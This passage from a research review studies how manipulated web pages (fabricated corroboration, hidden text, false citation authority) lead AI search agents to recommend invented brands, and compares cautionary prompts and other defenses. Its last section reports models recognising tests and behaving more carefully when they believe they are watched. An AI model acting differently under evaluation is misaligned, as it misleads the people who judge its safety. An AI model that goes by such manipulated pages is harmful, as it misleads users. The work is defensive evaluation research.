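Only 64 of the 120 questions have an invented brand attached, and the published percentages are consistent with about 60 exposed runs per model and version. For example, Bi and colleagues report a rate of 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 on bare assertions, which would match 19 endorsements in 64 exposed runs. The same 19 endorsements would be 15.8% of all 120 questions. With so few runs, the margin of error ranges from about 8 percentage points for the lowest rates to 12 or 13 for rates near 50%.

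### Apparent corroboration makes a claim harder to reject

Each model ran once with an ordinary prompt and once with a cautionary one, which contained a warning about fake brands and reviews and an instruction to check unfamiliar brands against independent sources. The table shows the fooled rates for six of the ten models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Ordinary: bare | Ordinary: in context | Ordinary: corroborated | Cautionary: bare | Cautionary: in context | Cautionary: corroborated |
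|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
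| Average of all ten | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 28.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |

Under either prompt, eight of the ten models endorsed the invented brands more often with corroboration than without it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest increase under the ordinary prompt, going from the second-lowest endorsement rate on bare assertions to the sixth-lowest on corroborated claims. A test that used only bare assertions would therefore have overstated its resistance to false claims.

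Agents were also worse at noticing what was wrong with the evidence when assertions were corroborated. GPT-5.5 scored this from 0 to 2, giving a 2 to agents that identified a specific sign of manipulation and gave the evidence less weight. Under the ordinary prompt, the average score fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for corroborated ones.

The number of false pages in the collection stayed the same throughout, so the difference comes from their presentation. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* also found an effect of presentation. Its agents adopted a false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the supporting documents looked like academic papers and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Adding documents had little effect, as the average adoption rate was 54.7% with one document and 58.3% with five. In SearchGEO, more sources made a large difference. The results may differ because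 a single document that looks like a paper from a respected institution is already persuasive.

### Why recovery is hard to measure

Under the ordinary prompt, agents verified the brand in about 2% of exposed runs. The cautionary prompt raised this to about 17% for all three versions of the claim. Endorsement still rose from 28.6% to 38.6% as the claim gained support, so a drop in verification can't explain the increase.

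The 17% probably understates how much the agents checked. It does not count an agent that looks for independent information about an invented brand and finds none, although finding nothing is a good reason for doubt.

The recovery figures come from very few runs. Under the ordinary prompt, agents adopted a claim and then verified it in only two runs for each version of the claim. Under the cautionary prompt, agents that did so recovered in 9 of 11 runs for bare assertions, 6 of 9 for claims in context, and 2 of 3 for corroborated claims. That is 17 of 23 runs, although Bi and colleagues conclude that cautionary prompts rarely turn verification into recovery. The rare event was adopting a brand and then verifying it, which happened in 23 of roughly 1,800 exposed runs.

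Adoption is also hard to observe. GPT-5.6 Sol's records contain no text between its searches and its final answer, so the test could never register an adoption for that model. The detection software also makes mistakes. Bi and colleagues print one run in which the agent criticized a web page for repeatedly recommending a power bank brand. They point out that the software misclassified the recommendation as the agent's own and later recorded a recovery. A cautionary prompt could make such errors more common, because it encourages agents to discuss dubious pages. This might explain why the number of Claude Opus 4.8 runs with a detected adoption rose from 1 to 11 under the cautionary prompt.

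### Reaching the evidence that would correct an error

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, separated the steps of a correction more clearly, although they studied models' own mistakes rather than planted pages. They recorded a model's wrong answer to a question, replayed it as an earlier turn in the conversation, and varied the evidence the model received next.

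Three of four open-weight models could recover from a confident wrong answer when given passages containing the right answer, answering correctly 93% to 95% of the time. The fourth, Nvidia's Nemotron, answered correctly 57.2% of the time, down from 73.2% without the wrong answer.

The agents had more trouble getting to the evidence. In a separate experiment, Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the right answer at the top of the first search results, but the two agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. When the researchers gave the agents the decisive passage directly, accuracy was 18 percentage points higher for Nemotron and 35 points higher for Qwen3.5 than when the page topped the results. Even with the passage, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. This experiment used only 25 or 26 questions per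 agent, and both models are small.

The agents in HAE-GEO face the same obstacle. Search results show them only each page's title, so they can't learn from an accurate page unless they open it. If a brand is invented, there may be no page that says it is fake.

The timing of a false claim also matters. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived midway, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote the report. Doing more research after reading a false claim evidently gives an agent a chance to drop it.

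That doesn't necessarily mean the agent reconsidered the claim. WebThinker, a research program that condenses its notes as it works, had a lower rate than the simpler DeerFlow when the documents arrived first (27.7% against 53.3%), but not when they arrived last (87.7% against 83.3%). WebThinker may have lost some early documents while condensing its notes.

The researchers kept only documents that five models had each classed as misleading when checking them individually, and the agents ran on three of those five models. A model can therefore reject a document when its only task is to check it, yet rely on that document during a long research job.

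### More searching and more reasoning

Bi and colleagues compared searching in several rounds with one-shot retrieval, in which the model had to answer from the full text of the top pages from a single search. They tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Qwen3.8-27B under both prompts. In all four comparisons, the model endorsed fewer invented brands when it could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. The benefit remained for questions where the model saw the invented brand under both methods, so it did not come only from avoiding the false pages.

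However, the models' scores for recognizing bad evidence changed little. An agent that reads more pages may find better-supported brands to recommend without recognizing that another brand is fake. It would then give good advice, but it might not detect the fake brand when the user asks about it directly.

Explicit reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it acts or answers, helped both models:

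| Model and prompt | Fooled rate, reasoning off | Fooled rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, ordinary | 47.8% | 38.1% |
| Kimi K3, cautionary | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | 50.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, cautionary | 43.3% | 23.5% |

Turning on reasoning helped Qwen3.8-27B more than adding the cautionary prompt did, while the prompt helped Kimi K3 more. Both models did best with the two together. Reasoning also raised their scores for recognizing bad evidence, which repeated searching had not reliably done.

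### What a cautionary prompt costs

The cautionary prompt added an average of 1.8 searches or page visits per question and raised token use by 24.5%. The increase ranged from 9% for GLM-5.2 to 52% for Claude Opus 4.8. The extra tokens did not guarantee better resistance. GLM-4.7-Flash used about 18% more and still endorsed invented brands in roughly half of its exposed runs.

Usefulness also fell for all ten models, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with the largest drop for Claude Opus 4.8. These drops probably overstate the real loss of usefulness, because the judge did not know which brands were invented and could give an answer credit for clear advice to buy a product that does not exist. Under the ordinary prompt, all ten models scored higher for usefulness with the false pages present than in the clean condition. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 1.69 with them and 1.35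 without. The cautionary prompt had no consistent effect in the clean condition, where no false pages could inflate the scores. Four models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

The benefit of such a prompt depends on the kind of false evidence. When Chen and colleagues added their source-checking prompt to Gemini 3 Flash in SearchGEO, the success rate of false agreement fell from 72.7% to 54.5%, but the rate for false authority backed by citations did not fall (65.9% before and 68.2% after). In the prompt, they told the model to look for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and several planted pages that cite one another can appear to meet that requirement.

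In FORGE, a warning about unfamiliar brands made the results worse, perhaps because the models had a fixed set of pages and could not search again.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested a second agent that reviewed each finished report claim by claim. Without a defense, 60% to 76% of DeerFlow's reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. A cautionary prompt lowered this to between 37% and 57%, and the second agent lowered it to between 20% and 58%. With both defenses, the range was 15% to 62%, and one model did worse than with either defense alone. The second agent searched the same mixture of real and false documents, so it could find the false ones again and take them as confirmation.

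Asking a model to judge its own answer without new evidence may not help much either. On SearchGEO's consumer technology questions, Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers from 0 to 1. Models rated answers that endorsed a false target 0.61 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini, without knowing about the manipulation, rated the same answers 0.30. The two ratings were much closer for answers that had not endorsed the target.

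### Why SearchGEO reported much lower rates

In SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a target and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of cases. In HAE-GEO, every model had a fooled rate of at least 26% under the ordinary prompt. Both tests promote invented brands and count a hedged recommendation as an endorsement, so neither of these factors explains the difference.

One difference is that SearchGEO's overall rate averages six kinds of manipulation, three of which almost never work. DeepSeek V4 Flash was tested in both, so it allows the most direct comparison. Its overall rate in SearchGEO was 20.1%, about half its rate in HAE-GEO. But on the three kinds of manipulation that imitate credible evidence, its rates were 22.7%, 34.1% and 61.4%. These average 39.4%, close to its 39.1% average across the three versions in HAE-GEO. The tasks differ, so a match this close is partly luck, but it suggests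 that including the three kinds that almost never work accounts for most of this model's gap.

Averaging can't explain the scores near zero, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini also resisted the more persuasive kinds. Differences between models could be part of the explanation, because HAE-GEO's ten models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol but neither of these two. They are probably not all of it. Bi and colleagues print a separate run in which a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose among three brands of children's shoes, two of them invented. The model called its information on the invented brands reliable and advised choosing between them by the child's age. A single run chosen as an illustration can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the model's perfect score in SearchGEO doesn't carry over to every task.

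The form of the question probably matters more. Bi and colleagues print three HAE-GEO questions, and each names an invented brand. One, for example, asks whether a power bank maker is reliable. SearchGEO's questions describe a need, such as supplements for type 2 diabetes, so a model can choose familiar options instead, as it could with Liu and colleagues' invented keyboard.

HAE-GEO also consists largely of shopping questions. In SearchGEO, false authority backed by citations succeeded in 65.7% of consumer technology cases but only 23.1% of health cases and 18.2% of finance cases. Running the same models on both sets of questions would show how much each difference contributes, but nobody has done this.

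### How the measure changes the verdict on a model

HAE-GEO's fooled rate is calculated by software that applies fixed rules to the text of each answer. Separately, the GPT-5.5 judge scored how well each agent handled the invented brands, and was told to give 0 to any answer that recommended one, however weakly. Under the cautionary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.83 out of 2, so at most 8.5% of its answers could have scored 0. Yet the software counted about 23% of the model's exposed runs as endorsements.

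The judge and the rules must therefore have scored many of the same answers differently. The rules may have misclassified cautious wording as praise, or the judge may have been too lenient. In one of the printed examples, the judge gave full marks to an answer that still included conditional advice on buying the invented brand. With the cautionary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed invented brands in nearly a quarter of cases if the rules are right, or in fewer than a tenth if the judge is right. This difference in scoring may also explain some of the gap with SearchGEO, which relied on a judge model for its main score.

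With the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on only one of the two measures. Its fooled rates barely changed, but the judge's score for how it handled invented brands rose from 1.02 to 1.55.

A test that counts only how often a model repeats a false claim can miss cases where the model declines to answer. In Pagadala and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss model had the correct evidence while a user insisted that a wrong answer was right. The model repeated the wrong answer in only 4.7% of responses, but its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4%, largely because it declined to answer more often.

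The ranking of SearchGEO's two safest models also depends on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lower endorsement rate, but 8 of its answers moved noticeably toward the target without endorsing it, compared with 3 of GPT-5.4-mini's. Even with its two endorsements, GPT-5.4-mini therefore had fewer affected answers in total. It did far worse on the OpenClaw questions, where Chen and colleagues used hidden text in four cases and got it to recommend an invented add-on in all of them. Hidden text had never worked on it in the main test.

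## How publishers adapt to the models that read them

In SearchGEO, FORGE and HAE-GEO, researchers wrote the manipulated pages before the models answered any questions. On the web, publishers often look at a released model's answers and then rewrite their pages. Those pages don't exist until people use the model, so nobody can collect them in advance, and publishers would have written different ones for a different model.

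### Books in the attic

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyzes this problem for programs that accept or reject people or messages. In its example, a school might choose applicants by the number of books in their household, because that number predicts how well a child does at school. But parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads.

The paper describes a game with two players. "Jury" publishes a rule *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each case. "Contestant" sees the rule and can change the features of a case from *x* to *y* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant's payoff is

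*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Jury's payoff is the share of cases it classifies correctly, judged by what each case was before Contestant made any changes. Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it makes a change only if the change costs less than 2.

A Jury that knows the costs can plan for this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra book costs 0.04 and the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, so it sets the bar at 150. A family with 101 books will buy the 49 it needs for 1.96, but a family with 100 won't buy 50 for 2. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but a family with 120 books, which should already have qualified, has to buy 30 more. Similarly, an accurate web page can lose its place because its publisher doesn't optimize it.

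Hardt and colleagues used their method to build a spam filter and compared it with a standard one on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half the reviews were spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily add words but loses money by removing a link or phone number, and calculated how spammers would respond to each filter. When spammers gamed the filters even slightly, the new filter was more accurate than the standard one, including when those assumptions were partly wrong. The spammers' responses were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real spammers would have behaved.

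Keeping the rule secret helps only for a while, because outsiders can learn a lot about it from its decisions. Even a designer who knows the cost function may be unable to calculate the best rule. Hardt and colleagues proved that approximating it is computationally intractable for some cost functions, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to finding even a locally optimal rule.

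### Risk that depends on the model

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, a theory from 2020 about models that change the data they are meant to predict. In ordinary machine learning, a model's risk is its average loss (a measure of error) on data from a fixed source *D*:

fixed risk of *θ* = average of loss(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*

Here *θ* is the model and *z* is one case, such as a web page with the correct verdict on it. Performative risk replaces *D* with *D*(*θ*), the data that exist once *θ* is in use:

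performative risk of *θ* = average of loss(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Changing the model now changes the pages as well as the verdict on each one. A fixed test set measures only the change in verdicts.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it. Its developer could collect new data, retrain and end up with the same model. A stable model isn't necessarily the best choice, since deploying another model might have led to easier data.

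An invented example shows the difference. A search agent has to decide which of 100 product pages to trust, of which 80 are accurate and 20 misleading. Its developer is considering two rules:

- Rule A trusts a page that lists at least three test measurements. On pages saved before release, it rejects 8 accurate pages and trusts 2 misleading ones, for 10 errors.
- Rule B trusts a page if its site has published product tests for five years. On the same pages, it rejects 12 accurate pages and trusts 4 misleading ones, for 16 errors.

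The developer picks rule A because it does better on the test. After the release, 15 of the 18 misleading publishers that rule A had rejected add invented measurements to their pages. Rule A now trusts 17 misleading pages and still rejects 8 accurate ones, for 25 errors. Rule B would still make 16 errors, because nobody can quickly give a site a five-year history. Suppose the developer switches to rule B and the publishers remove the invented measurements, which no longer help them.

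| | Saved pages | Pages while A is in use | Pages while B is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by rule A | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Errors by rule B | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Rule A has a fixed risk of 10% and a performative risk of 25%. Rule B's risk is 16% by both measures, so it is the better rule to release even though it does worse on the test. Neither rule is stable, because whichever one is in use, the other does better on the newest pages. A developer who always retrains on the newest pages would switch between them forever. If the publishers instead left the invented measurements up, rule B would still do better than rule A on the newest pages after its release, and the developer would stop switching.

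According to the theory, retraining converges to a stable model if the data shift only slightly when the model changes and the loss is smooth with a single, well-defined minimum. That model's performative risk is close to the lowest possible. A choice between two yes-or-no rules for judging pages does not meet these conditions. It is unclear whether the web meets them, because nobody knows how strongly publishers react when a model changes.

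### Copying the winner

Researchers at the Technion in Israel, including Oren Kurland and Moshe Tennenholtz, have studied publishers' reactions for years under the name competitive search. In their early experiments, students edited short documents to rank higher for an assigned query. The students didn't know how the ranker worked and saw only the latest ranking and their rivals' documents. Those who lost tended to copy from the document that had just won. Game theory supports this strategy, because past rankings are the only evidence of what ranks well.

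*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with language models. Each competition covered 30 queries with commercial intent and ran for 30 rounds. Four or five players competed for each query, all using the same small model but with different personas, such as a professional editor or an English teacher. In every round, each player received recent rankings and rewrote its document. The study compared the results with those of a seven-round student competition.

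| | Students | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents after seven rounds, out of four | 3.8 | 3.6 to 3.75 |
| Quality grade, out of 3 | 2.05 to 2.15 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Wins by the best player, compared with chance | 2.6 times | 1.4 times |

The models copied winners too, and their documents were more alike than the students'. They made large edits at first and smaller ones in later rounds, so the content largely stopped changing. When the players were Google's Gemma 2, only about half of the five documents still differed from one another at the end. In the longer five-player competitions, quality fell very slightly, while relevance to the query showed no clear trend.

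The loss of diversity may come partly from the setup, since players that share a model are likely to write alike. The choice of model affected the competition more than the choice of ranker did. Telling the players not to copy kept more documents distinct but reduced their quality and relevance, probably because the winning documents they would have copied tend to be good. The quality grades cover only top-ranked documents, and the graders often disagreed.

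*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) also reports the copying in competitions between people and language models. It adds that rankers that favor machine-written text give publishers a reason to produce more of it. Better tools could speed this up. In *RLRF* (2025), language models trained on a ranker's feedback beat models that had only seen examples of past rankings.

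### Whether the pages ever settle

In game theory, publishers have settled when they reach a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can gain by changing a page while the others leave theirs alone. If no equilibrium exists, at least one publisher always has a reason to edit.

Search companies can discourage copying by rewarding variety, but this may keep the pages changing. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed two common ways to reward variety in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*. One of them favors pages that cover neglected aspects of a query, such as the price or color of a phone. When the aspects are spread evenly around a center, every publisher's best choice is the same page at that center, so the pages stop changing but the results have no variety. When the aspects are uneven, there may be no equilibrium among three publishers.

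The second method penalizes a page for resembling those ranked above it. Two publishers then settle on different pages, but with three there may again be no equilibrium. Reinman and colleagues show that a ranker can guarantee an equilibrium by scoring each page on what it adds for the user beyond the pages above it. With the second method, this scoring also guarantees variety. Their proofs assume that publishers know exactly how the ranker works.

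Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, moved the competition from rankings to answers with citations. Each page is a point on a map of possible content, and the answer is a mixture of the model's own knowledge and the average of the pages closest to the question. A publisher's payoff in the main simulations is

share of citations − 0.5 × distance from the original page

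The distance term penalizes publishers for departing from what they wanted to say. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each setting. In each simulation, five publishers took turns improving their payoffs for up to 1,000 steps.

Whether the pages settled depended on how the engine divided citations among them. When the page closest to the answer received all the credit, the pages almost never settled, because a tiny edit could gain or lose all of it. When citations rose gradually with closeness and the answer drew on all five pages, the pages always settled. Settling was less likely when the answer used only the closest few pages. This case is more relevant because real answer engines also select a few pages from many.

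Giving all the credit to one page usually produced more relevant answers and citations than the gradual rules did, even though the pages kept changing. But answers based entirely on the publishers' pages were less relevant when one page got all the credit.

The simulations represent each page as a point on a map, at some distance from a question. They can measure how much pages change, but they can't measure deception because a point can't be false. They also assume that publishers have full information, which Mordo and colleagues' players lacked.

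### When the platform adapts too

In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated a publisher and an answer engine that respond to each other using real text. In each round, the publisher sees the engine's current defense and rewrites its pages with AutoGEO, Wu and colleagues' automated method. The engine compares the old and new versions, infers what the publisher is doing and updates its defense.

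In the simulation, a standard defense that warns the model about suspicious pages lost most of its effect over five rounds of shopping questions. The rewritten pages became worse than the originals, and the answers became less useful than in the clean condition. Early rewrites mostly changed the formatting, but later ones accumulated claims that the original page did not support. Defenses that researchers test only on fixed attacks tend to do worse against attackers who adapt.

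Xu and colleagues then added a reward. The engine ranked a page higher if the rewrite made facts from the earlier version easier to find, and lower if the rewrite matched known manipulation patterns. A language model gave the rewritten pages an average quality score of 0.760, compared with 0.724 under the warning alone, and the answers averaged 0.520, compared with 0.506. These small gains suggest that a publisher who can benefit from real improvements will make more of them. The reward worked less well when the researchers told the publisher about it, but it still worked better than the warning.

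The main score in the paper shows a much larger advantage, but it is a poor measure of a defense. It adds the share of visibility that the defense removes to the change in visibility from the clean condition. If a page's visibility is *g*₀ at the start, *g*ₐ after the rewrite with no defense, and *g*ₓ with the defense, the score is

(*g*ₐ − *g*ₓ)/*g*ₐ + (*g*ₓ − *g*₀)/*g*₀ = (*g*ₓ/*g*₀) × (1 − *g*₀/*g*ₐ)

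As long as the page keeps some visibility, this score is positive whenever the rewrite would have worked without a defense, regardless of how well the defense works. For shopping questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the published figures imply that undefended rewrites gained about 19% in the reward simulation and 1% in the warning simulation. Much of the difference in scores therefore reflects how effective the rewrites were.

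The reward also uses a page's earlier version as the standard for truth, so it gives no credit for an accurate new fact and can't detect a claim that was false from the start. Checking against outside pages missed many invented claims when the simulated publisher controlled the outside page.

Xu and colleagues simulated only one publisher adapting, but others adapt too. Puerto and colleagues found that the gains from optimization shrink as more pages use it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, concludes that an experiment with a single optimizing publisher can't predict the eventual outcome of the competition. It recommends repeating each test with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pages optimized. The benchmark in *Beyond the Vacuum* also varies how many competitors optimize.

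### One text, many copies of the same model

Publishers have more reason to adapt to a widely used model than to a crowd of human readers, because the model's copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a misleading page has a one in ten chance of convincing any given reader. Among 1,000 people who judge independently, it convinces about 100. Among 1,000 identical copies of a model, it convinces either all of them or none, though the average is still 100.

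Trying several drafts helps a publisher more when the readers are copies of one model than when they are different people. If each of ten drafts has an independent 10% chance of working on the model, at least one works 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), and that draft then convinces all 1,000 copies. The average number of copies convinced rises from 100 with one draft to about 650 with ten. A publisher who tried the drafts on one person would learn very little about the other 999.

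Real copies are less alike than this, because they choose words partly at random and run their own searches. Two people who ask the same question may get answers based on different pages, so a text that works once may reach only some of the other users.

Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models. If this continues, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but when two of them are wrong, they will give the same wrong answer more often.

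*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. It was about the same without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. In earlier research on other questions, human forecasters' errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3.

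Both papers concern ordinary errors, whereas manipulated pages seem to work less reliably across models. SearchGEO's most successful manipulation often fooled some models but never Claude Sonnet 4.6, and AutoGEO's rewriting rules lost some of their effect on other engines. A publisher can therefore expect some benefit on other models, but would usually do better by tuning pages to the most popular one.

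### What holds publishers back

Publishers know far less than most of these theories assume. A publisher who checks an answer engine sees the answer and its citations, but usually not the pages the model read but didn't use or those the ranker left out. Retrieval also varies, so publishers can't easily tell whether an edit worked. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether less-informed publishers would settle on stable strategies sooner.

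Search companies also change their rankers, models and filters, which can make a publisher's earlier edit useless or harmful. The same edit may help a publisher on one engine and hurt it on another. Most businesses need pages that people want to read, which limits how far they can tailor those pages to a model.

It is hard to measure how quickly publishers on the live web respond to a new model. Pages change for many reasons, and an outsider can rarely tell which edits were meant to improve a ranking, so researchers turned to controlled competitions. But some sellers in China's GEO trade already work in a loop, checking the AI systems' answers before and after they publish.

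## Should tests of future search environments include adversarial content?

The evidence favors including adversarial content, in amounts that depend on what the tester wants to learn. A test with only harmless added pages would be enough if manipulated pages did little damage in practice, or if the models that handle clutter best also resisted manipulation best. The first condition looks false for at least some topics. The second is largely untested. Yu and colleagues tried both kinds of page, but on only one small model, so their results can't show whether models that handle clutter better also resist manipulation better.

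### Manipulated pages already have buyers

The Apollo-9 broadcast showed that a few paid articles can change an assistant's answer. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, measured a network of accounts that publish such articles. They paid a Chinese GEO vendor to publish two articles about a company they had made up, then searched for other accounts promoting the same clients as the accounts that posted them. An account counted as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with other accounts, or joined same-day bursts of posts about one client. They found 3,755 such accounts on three publishing platforms, analyzed 1,985 of them, and classed 466,357 of those accounts' articles as paid promotion. The median account on Bilibili, the main platform, had nine followers, so the vendor is very unlikely to have been relying on human subscribers.

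The researchers then asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in nine product categories that the network targets. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting apparent copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%. Counting every page that named the client raised it to 20%, but that figure includes genuine coverage. For ChatGPT, the first two shares were 0%.

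These shares come from questions the network was already trying to influence, so they would be much too high for searches in general. Many of the articles may not be adversarial either, since most clients sell ordinary goods and an unlabeled advert can still be accurate. In a second set of 14 categories, assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers and the category's leading brand in 68%, but clients that published more were not named more often. The study is therefore good evidence that the trade exists and that assistants read its articles, but weaker evidence that the articles change what assistants recommend.

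The articles also changed with circumstances. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, lists and buying guides grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. After the 315 Gala featured ranked lists, the share of articles with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. One bicycle brand's campaign changed within days in early September, when 71 of 80 new articles avoided rankings. Some warned that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then gave the brand's "real" standing.

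Tang and colleagues can show only that these changes coincided, and clients may have started buying something else. The timing also suggests a reaction to assistants in general and to bad publicity, rather than to any one model. Even so, a tester who saved the network's articles in December 2025 would have had a poor sample of what it was publishing nine months later.

The last step in the argument is that a test with only harmless pages can't expose the failures that false pages cause, because it can't show how a model weighs a false claim. Accuracy barely moved when synthetic digests filled most of the search results in Yu and colleagues' study, whereas one false article sharply cut GPT-5's accuracy in Shah and Ozgur's generated web. The studies used different models and questions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much more harm false pages do, but the argument doesn't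 depend on the size of that gap.

### Reasons to leave it out

Planted instructions are rare on the open web, and most are crude. That is a good reason not to fill a test with them, but it has little bearing on whether to include fabricated evidence.

Some models also resist almost every manipulation in a particular test, but that resistance may not carry over to other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score in SearchGEO but not in FORGE. The software around a model also affects its resistance. Chen and colleagues found that OpenClaw's default setup raised the success rate of false authority by 31.8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and lowered it by 11.4 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A model's good score on one task is therefore a weak reason to skip the test on another, though it is reasonable to drop manipulations that no current model falls for.

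Nobody can forecast future tactics, which is a more serious objection to including manipulation in tests. But leaving it out means assuming that nobody will try it, which is less plausible. Some features of a campaign change more slowly than its wording. In the network that Tang and colleagues described, the titles changed, but the accounts kept posting about the same clients in the same weeks and copying articles between platforms, often within an hour. Testers can reproduce that pattern and vary the text.

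A tactic developed on one product can work on others too. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published pages for 80 invented brands on a live website. Each brand had one plain page and five rewritten with different GEO methods, all with the same specifications and almost the same price. A method with no effect would come first about 17% of the time. CORE, a method partly tuned on ChatGPT's rankings, came first 76.3% of the time on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same text through its API, ranked CORE's version close to last on average. So the objection still holds as a limit on what a test covers, which is the tactics in it and perhaps some similar ones.

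Publishing test material could help the people whose methods it imitates. Luo and Chen reply that sellers already use these methods and that defenders need a way to measure them, but they still keep their altered pages private. Chen and colleagues publish their code, questions and scores, and release the manipulated pages only to people who agree not to put them on the web. Restricting the pages makes a test harder for outsiders to check, but it also keeps the test useful for longer, because the pages are less likely to end up in training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), on filters for planted instructions, warns that comparisons of these filters don't check whether the test material was in a filter's training data. The risk of helping manipulators is a reason to restrict the pages, but it doesn't weaken the case for running the test.

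### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

Testers' pages may look artificial enough for a model to realize it is being tested. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The giveaways were often simple, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

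Models can spot a test when asked, and some also consider unprompted whether they are in one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of the models tested considered, in a majority of samples, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated.

A model that suspects it is in a safety test may take more care than usual, which makes it look safer than it is, while a model that believes nothing is real may take less care. In fraud tests described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), agents seemed aware of the simulation in at least seven English-language cases. Agents in those tests sometimes carried out a harmful action while advising against it in the "real world".

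These experiments involved chat, coding, security and fraud, so their rates may not carry over to a shopper's question with ten web pages attached, which looks much more like ordinary use than a coding exam does. Comparing a manipulated run with a clean one doesn't remove the problem, because a model that recognizes the test in both runs and becomes cautious may reject a false page that would have fooled it in real use.

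Recognizing manipulation is different, and desirable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that SearchGEO's results looked coordinated, even though the researchers had edited the pages by hand to remove shared traces. Real campaigns also leave such traces. In the network Tang and colleagues studied, 14% of the promotional articles they compared had a title nearly identical to one on another account. Removing every sign of coordination may therefore make test pages less realistic.

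The best reply to this objection is to build tests from real material. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write one. GPT-5.2 labeled these conversations as tests about as often as it did conversations from real use. A search test could similarly use real questions and saved pages, with as few invented parts as possible. The objection still weakens any claim that a low attack success rate proves a model safe.

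### Three chances that multiply

Tests that guarantee placement overstate harm if anyone reads their results as forecasts, and Chen and colleagues warn against doing so. For a single manipulated page, the chance that it corrupts an answer is

chance retrieved × chance read once retrieved × chance endorsed once read

A page is retrieved when it appears in the search results, and read when the model receives its text. An agent that sees only titles until it opens a page can therefore retrieve a page without reading it.

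Here is a hypothetical example. A seller publishes a page promoting a fake product, and people ask 10,000 questions on the subject.

| | Retrieved | Read | Endorsed | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page, old model | 5% | 40% | 30% | 60 |
| Page with a better title, old model | 10% | 60% | 30% | 180 |
| Page with a better title, new model | 10% | 60% | 15% | 90 |

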